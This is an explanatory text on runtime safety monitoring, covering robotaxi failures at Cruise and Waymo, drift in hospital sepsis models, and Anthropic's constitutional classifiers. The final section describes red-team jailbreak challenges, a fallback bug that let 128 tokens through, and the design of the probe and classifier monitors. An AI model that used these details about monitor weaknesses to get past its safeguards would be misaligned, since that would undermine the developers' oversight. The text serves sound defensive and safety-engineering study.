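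A simpler rule could have prevented the dragging. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to move. The rule would have to apply whenever the car might have hit a person, because this car misidentified the crash. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Waiting reduces availability, because a stationary car blocks the street. Cruise was already in dispute with the city over congestion and interference with emergency crews, which may have made pulling over more attractive.

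The fourth claim, that the system stays safe in service, also depends on the company learning from failures. The remote staff apparently knew about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information to regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Earlier warnings included a collision with a fire engine that injured a passenger. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, though Cruise's figure was based on less than a million miles.

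### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

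The software already had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way. Neither the rule nor the change in prediction had a new purpose or was obviously dangerous, and the fault appeared only when they were combined.

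Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, within about two weeks of the release reaching most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The corrected software reached every car between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last update. At about two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the new software.

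Outsiders had also noticed the problem. NHTSA opened its investigation in October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA judged from the number of miles Waymo was driving that there had probably been other cases. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were usually getting on and off buses. NHTSA asked the company whether it had agreed.

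At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

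The car stopped and requested help, as a monitored system should when uncertain, but the person who responded was wrong. The software fix had addressed one cause of cars passing school buses, but this incident had a different cause. A safety case has to support the broader claim that the car stays stopped despite an error by the software or a person.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*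 (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate per encounter with a stopped bus could still have fallen sharply. The period before the fix lasted only eight weeks and the period after it most of a year, and by spring 2026 the fleet was driving nearly four million miles a week. The later incidents show, however, that Waymo had not solved the problem by November 2025. Monitoring found it quickly, but the first remedy was too narrow or incomplete.

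Waymo responded differently to two other faults in 2026, narrowing the operational design domain until it could support its original claim again. After some cars slowed and then drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo added weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed freeway construction zones and continued at speed, according to another NHTSA notice. It could have done the same for school buses by keeping cars away from bus routes at pick-up times, including the route the Austin car was on that school morning, though this would have inconvenienced some passengers.

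New questions also continue to come up through crash monitoring. NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026.

### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The idea is central to UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. Koopman led its drafting. Under the standard, developers should use such indicators before and after release, and treat a crossed threshold as a fault in the safety case that needs correcting.

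Ordinary performance figures, such as total miles driven or the average crash rate, may be impressive, but you can't tell from them which part of the argument is no longer true. An indicator for Cruise might have counted how often a car lost track of a pedestrian within a few metres. Another, with a threshold of zero, could have counted how often a car moved after a possible collision with a person before anyone had checked.

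For the school buses, suppose the safety case claims that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The indicator is then:

**Illegal passes ÷ encounters with stopped school buses**

Suppose the fleet has 8,000 such encounters in four weeks. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the company should expect 0.8 illegal passes in that time. One pass would mean little. The company therefore sets the alarm at three, and the chance of a false alarm in any four-week period is about

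**1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/2) ≈ 5%**

If a bad software release raises the rate to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to eight and the alarm has a 99% chance of sounding in that period. If the rate only doubles, the chance is 22% per period, so the company might not notice for several months. A lower threshold would catch small changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

The count must not rely only on the cars' own records, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus may record neither an encounter nor a violation. The buses in Austin have cameras that film passing traffic, and these are a useful independent source. For the indicator to do more than document the problem, the company also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm, such as by returning to the previous software or suspending service near schools.

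### What the law requires

The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles come in two versions. One is a regulation, which should take effect in early 2027, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and European Union members. The other is for countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States, which must write the requirements into their own law.

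Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's comparison with average drivers would help to show that its vehicles meet this standard, but would not be enough to prove it. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and services with no driver on board need a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false information, which would discourage conduct like Cruise's. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services under permits before then.

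The United States does not generally require federal approval before a driverless car goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA requires crash reports, investigates possible defects and can demand recalls, so most of its control comes after release. States decide who may operate. In California, companies need permission from one agency to operate without a human driver and from another to charge for rides.

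### Who checks the company's case

The offshore safety cases that Wilkinson described depended on an independent regulator who could reject them, but an American robotaxi company largely chooses its own criteria and judges its own evidence. It also decides which situations are realistic enough to consider, and it can get this wrong. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that robotaxis will inevitably meet dangers that other people cause, and must respond reasonably to the vast majority of them.

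Waymo answers that its record is unusually open. Federal rules require it to report crashes, it publishes the data behind its comparisons, and journals have reviewed its methods. It also says an independent audit found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice. These are real checks that few competitors match. When IIHS studied several robotaxi companies, it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo's mileage was available. But the published data mostly cover crashes, and the school-bus violations didn't cause any. An audit of procedures also can't guarantee that a remote assistant will answer correctly in a given case.

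Waymo also argues against waiting for perfect technology. It cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones. If the crash figures are right, this is a good reason to keep the service running while engineers improve it, but a much weaker reason to keep driving past school buses at pick-up time. A company can suspend one risky part of its service and keep most of the benefit. Regulators could make that decision easier to check by requiring companies to publish their safety performance indicators, including the thresholds and what happened each time a car crossed one.

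## Sepsis alarms in hospitals and performance that drifts after release

A hospital's prediction model can get worse without an attacker, because patients, treatments and record-keeping all change over time. This decline can happen without a visible mistake that a camera could record, such as a driverless car passing a stopped school bus. The model keeps producing scores, and nobody can tell that a score is wrong by looking at it alone.

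Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, resemble those of many other conditions. Many hospitals therefore use a model that calculates each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. These hospitals also need a separate monitor to check that the model still works.

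### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer. It covered 38,455 hospital stays over ten months in 2018 and 2019. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US government institute that supported the research, gives the main results:

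- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.
- The model missed 1,709 of these, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%.
- It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Roughly 6,100 of these alerts were false.

Staff had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

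In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh doesn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thinks its definition of sepsis is of little use to hospitals or patients.

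The model was poor from the start, at least for Michigan's purposes, and its performance drifted later, during the pandemic. In April 2020 the hospital switched the alerts off after nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the drift to a change in the patient population that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had once pointed to a bacterial infection might now mean COVID-19.

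*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Within three weeks of that case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had about a third fewer patients.

The count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the alerts may have been correct. Switching the model off was still reasonable, because the hospital's response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis, and overstretched nurses had more alerts to answer.

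### What the revised model achieves

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model at four American health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran it silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, so clinicians never saw the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also ran it silently, at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, without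 local retraining. The table gives results per hospital stay, using the clinical definition of sepsis on which Epic trained the model.

| Study | Stays | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

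The new version is clearly better. On the same patients at the four health systems, the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84. A 2025 emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi found a similar improvement, from 0.77 to 0.90. But most alerts are still false, partly because sepsis occurs in only a few per cent of stays.

The results also varied by hospital. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a threshold that works in one hospital may be badly wrong in another. The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

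Tuttle and colleagues question evaluating sepsis alarms once per hospital stay. Their per-stay test used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. This ignores false alerts given earlier to patients who later developed sepsis. When the team instead tested, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

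Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours to reduce the burden on staff. In the hourly test at Tufts, this lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than guessing, because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one. This drop may overstate the harm of silencing alerts, because the first alert could already have led a nurse to watch the patient closely.

None of the three studies measured whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a hospital that reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing alerts based on the original model, but the hospital only compared the periods before and after. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better.

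### How to watch for drift

Performance usually drifts more slowly than it did in 2020. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 performed in those years and in 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms in the later period, a change that a doctor on the ward would be unlikely to notice.

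*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes drift in the inputs from concept drift. Inputs drift when, for example, the patient population gets older. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, such as when a fever no longer suggests bacterial sepsis. A drift monitor checks for either kind across many patients, whereas the runway monitors checked one image at a time.

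It is easiest to start by monitoring the inputs, because this does not require knowing who developed sepsis. The hospital records how each input was distributed during a period when the model worked well, then compares each new week with that period. This can reveal an ageing population, or a software update that has changed the units of a blood test.

But input monitoring can raise many false alarms. If a hospital tracks 22 independent inputs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, the weekly chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. Input monitoring can also miss concept drift entirely. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The monitors on its 22 inputs raised occasional alarms from the beginning, but the alarms were unrelated to the amount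 of drift.

A more direct check is calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a model gives 500 patients a 20% risk, about 100 of them should develop sepsis. If 150 do, the model now underestimates the risk. The AUC might not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system that updates this comparison as outcomes arrive and selects recent stable data for recalibrating the model. Epic's scores need converting to probabilities first, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

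Every measurement also varies by chance, so the hospital needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which factories developed for the same purpose and hospitals already use in other quality work. One of these, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

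**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)**

Here *xₜ* is this week's measurement and *k* is slightly above the measurement's normal value. The sum *S* rises in weeks when the measurement exceeds *k* and falls in other weeks, but never below zero. The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a chosen limit.

For example, 9% or 10% of patients in the 24 hospitals had an alert on a given day before the pandemic. Suppose *k* is 10 and the limit is 5.

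| Week beginning, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients with an alert, % | Change in sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
| 14 | 15 | +5 | 6 (alarm) |
| 21 | 21 | +11 | 17 |

The alarm sounds at the end of the third week. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so a chart like this might have flagged the problem a few days before the nurses did, at most. It would be more useful for detecting a small, lasting change. If the share had settled at 12%, the sum would have reached 2, 4 and then 6, setting off the alarm in the third week, while a rule to investigate any week above 15% would never have been triggered.

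A hospital can monitor calibration the same way, by adding up the differences between outcomes and predicted risks. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) presents a CUSUM chart that does this using only the predictions and the outcomes.

An alarm shows something has changed, but someone still has to find out what. If the model's accuracy has dropped, the patients may be harder to assess, or the model may have learned a relationship that no longer holds. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital committee investigate, with doctors and nurses reporting anything odd. Depending on the cause, the remedy might be to correct a data feed, recalibrate or retrain the model, or switch it off for a while.

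### Outcomes that arrive late or that treatment changes

Calibration charts need outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive. Hospitals can identify most sepsis cases within days, but a model that predicts death within a year needs at least a year of follow-up. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested how such delays affect a monitor designed to detect a fall in precision. In a simulated service with 300 predictions a day, a one-week delay caused the alarm to sound several stages of drift late. With delays of months or years, which the paper considers realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never sounded during the simulation.

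One remedy is to track an event that usually precedes the outcome, such as a transfer to intensive care, though the link between the two may also drift. Another is to estimate calibration without outcomes, from patterns such as the average risk score among new patients. Developers can also simulate plausible changes before release to find out which would cause the most damage, but simulations can't show whether those changes have happened.

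Treatment causes a more awkward problem, because a correct alarm can prevent the event that would have shown it was correct. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would develop organ failure without extra treatment. The alerts lead doctors to treat some of these patients early, which prevents 20 cases. Only 20 of the 100 alerts now look correct in the records. The model is as accurate as before, but its apparent precision has fallen from 40% to 20%, and a hospital might switch it off even though its alerts helped prevent organ failure.

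Alerts can also bias results in the model's favor. In the studies of Epic's second version, a patient meets the definition of sepsis only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, a false alarm can become a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results, although sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels. The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided both biases, but a hospital that relies on the alerts can't keep the model silent.

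It is even worse when a harmful model appears accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death confirms the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is not useful for deciding on treatment, because better treatment would have led to fewer bad outcomes than the model predicted. Calibration charts are therefore safest for models whose predictions don't affect treatment, but hospital alarms are usually meant to affect it.

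Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, compare several remedies:

- **Withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients.** This gives a fair measurement, but becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care.
- **Track patients' health instead of the model's accuracy.** Health may fail to improve because staff ignore good alerts, or may improve for unrelated reasons.
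- **Include treatment as an input to the model.** This works only if treated and untreated patients are otherwise comparable after allowing for the recorded data. Doctors often treat people because they look ill in ways the record doesn't capture.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a CUSUM chart that accounts for treatment. The chart requires either that treated and untreated patients be comparable, as above, or that any bias in who receives treatment stay constant over time. Ansari and colleagues object that the chart becomes less effective as clinicians come to trust the model, which is also when the problem it addresses is worst.

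Their own method estimates how many bad outcomes the model's alerts have prevented and adds them back:

**True precision = observed precision + (share of all patients saved by the alerts ÷ share of all patients with an alert)**

In the example above, the observed precision is 20%. Alerts were raised for 10% of patients and saved 2% of all patients, so the corrected precision is 20% + (2% ÷ 10%) = 40%, which is the true value.

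The 2% is hard to know because it depends on an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients could bias that estimate, and the hospital can't rule them out from its records. The method performed well in simulations, but so far it handles only models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

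### A safety case for treatment advice

Unlike a sepsis alarm, the AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 typical patient states and recommends a dose of each treatment. It learned by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to a high reward. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

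Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) began a safety case for it in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, using AMLAS, the same method used for SMIRK's safety case. Doctors on the team defined four hazards, which were giving too much or too little of each treatment. The last column shows how often clinicians in the records made the hazardous decision when the situation arose.

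| Situation | Hazardous decision | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37% |

The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the other (third row) was not significant. The team then retrained the system with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision, a penalty they had found by trial and error was enough to change the recommendations.

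Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions across 984,269 decision points. The original system recommended 20,079 hazardous decisions, and the retrained one recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

The improvement is small because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. A separate monitor could block all of the remaining 18,929, since each hazard is a simple combination of measurements and doses. But it would sometimes be wrong. Festor and colleagues note that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and that some of the untreated patients in the records were probably dying and receiving only comfort care. A sensible compromise might be for the monitor to withhold the recommendation, explain why and leave the decision to the doctor.

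The team also estimated each policy's overall performance on a scale set by the reward. The original system scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians about 0. These figures are weak evidence that patients would benefit, because they come from records of what other people did and, as the team cautions, depend directly on the chosen reward.

Of the four claims, this evidence mostly supports the first, that the model rarely errs, and it covers only four kinds of error. The team had not yet tested the system on a ward or studied when doctors would follow its advice. The safety case also has no plan for detecting drift, even though the training records date from 2001 to 2012. Festor and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that should not be used on patients in its current form.

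### What regulators require after release

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022, the FDA required manufacturers to leave approved models unchanged. This prevented harmful updates but also stopped manufacturers from correcting drift.

A law passed in December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining if each new version reaches a stated sensitivity and precision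 on recent patients.

Such a plan permits updates but does not ensure that anyone notices when one is needed. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a model that gradually misses more cases may never cause an event that anyone traces back to it. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 encourages manufacturers to plan for performance monitoring, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Neither step created a general duty to track accuracy. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release.

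The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which the system's outputs distort the data it later learns from.

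As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices and on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to no later than 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. It does not specify how to correct for late outcomes or successful treatment, so a provider could follow its plan and still misjudge the model. The provider of a sepsis alarm also depends on hospitals for records of which patients became ill and how doctors treated them.

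## Classifiers that guard language models against misuse

Some users of a language model work hard to get past its safeguards, whereas patients don't try to fool a sepsis alarm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a jailbreak can often get around that training. Anthropic therefore guards its Claude models with classifiers, separate models that check a conversation as it happens and stop a reply that turns harmful. In a safety case, the trained refusals support the first claim, that the model rarely errs, and the classifiers support the second claim by serving as the runtime monitor.

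Anthropic first built these classifiers to stop people using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. A jailbreak that produces one vague answer is much less of a threat, because a novice would need many reliable answers to develop such a weapon and could not tell good advice from bad.

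### From written rules to classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version. It starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. The team turned the list into classifiers in three steps:

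1. A language model without any training in refusal wrote requests in every category, along with replies to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. Other programs reworded and translated these examples to make them more varied, and generated new jailbreak attempts.
3. The team fine-tuned language models on the labelled examples, adding a large set of ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

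The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. Harmless and dangerous chemistry share most of their vocabulary, so a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to block chemistry in general. A written list is also easy to change. When a new danger appears, the team can add a category, generate new examples and retrain.

The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users see the text as the model writes it. The output classifier therefore updates its score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply, but it cannot take back what the user has already seen.

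Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. On a sample of the participants' prompts, adding the input classifier reduced the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

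A software error caused what first appeared to be a universal jailbreak in one report. The output classifier worked, but the fallback failed, so participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. For an improved version, the team used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of allowed content and adjusted the thresholds. This version's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, or about one extra refusal in 260 conversations, and the classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, they reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. The test included only attacks that worked on a model without safeguards, and many were of kinds absent from the training data. No human red team had attacked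 this version.

Anthropic later opened a set of classifiers to a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Their success showed that a universal jailbreak was possible, but even these skilled participants each needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

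### Whole exchanges, two stages and a probe

Further testing exposed ways around the paired classifiers, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their first change was to use an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then scores the reply together with the request as the model writes the reply. It considers both because a reply such as "Yes, use twice as much" may be cooking advice or dangerous instructions, depending on the question. The change made the system harder to defeat but required 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to check every reply.

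The second change reduced the computation needed by splitting the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each leads only to a second check.

In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, less than half of what running the stronger classifier on everything would use. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, so that the single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much as the final system. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the team set the first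 threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests.

The third change was to use a linear probe as the first stage. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results:

**p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)**

Here *p_t* is the estimated probability, after token *t*, that the exchange is harmful. ψ_t contains the activations from every layer of the model at that token, *W* contains the weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 50% and a sum of 4 becomes about 98%.

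The model calculates its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on a large model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small model used as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so the team trained the probe on an average over 16 tokens. If *z_t* is the sum before σ converts it, the smoothed score is

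**z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) ÷ 16**

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The token scoring 8 would on its own give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The smoothed score is (15 × −4 + 8) ÷ 16 = −3.25, which gives about 4%. When the probe is in use, the system replaces this simple average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

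Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. The team therefore weighted each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its smoothed score, so a token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training then hardly penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless one.

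In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two:

**z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier**

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged.

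### Jailbreaks, refusals and cost

The next table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Costs are relative to the paired classifiers, a later generation than those of January 2025.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
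|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the paired classifiers worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. They found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

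The added running cost fell sharply. If the paired classifiers added about as much as the improved 2025 version did, the final system would add less than 1%.

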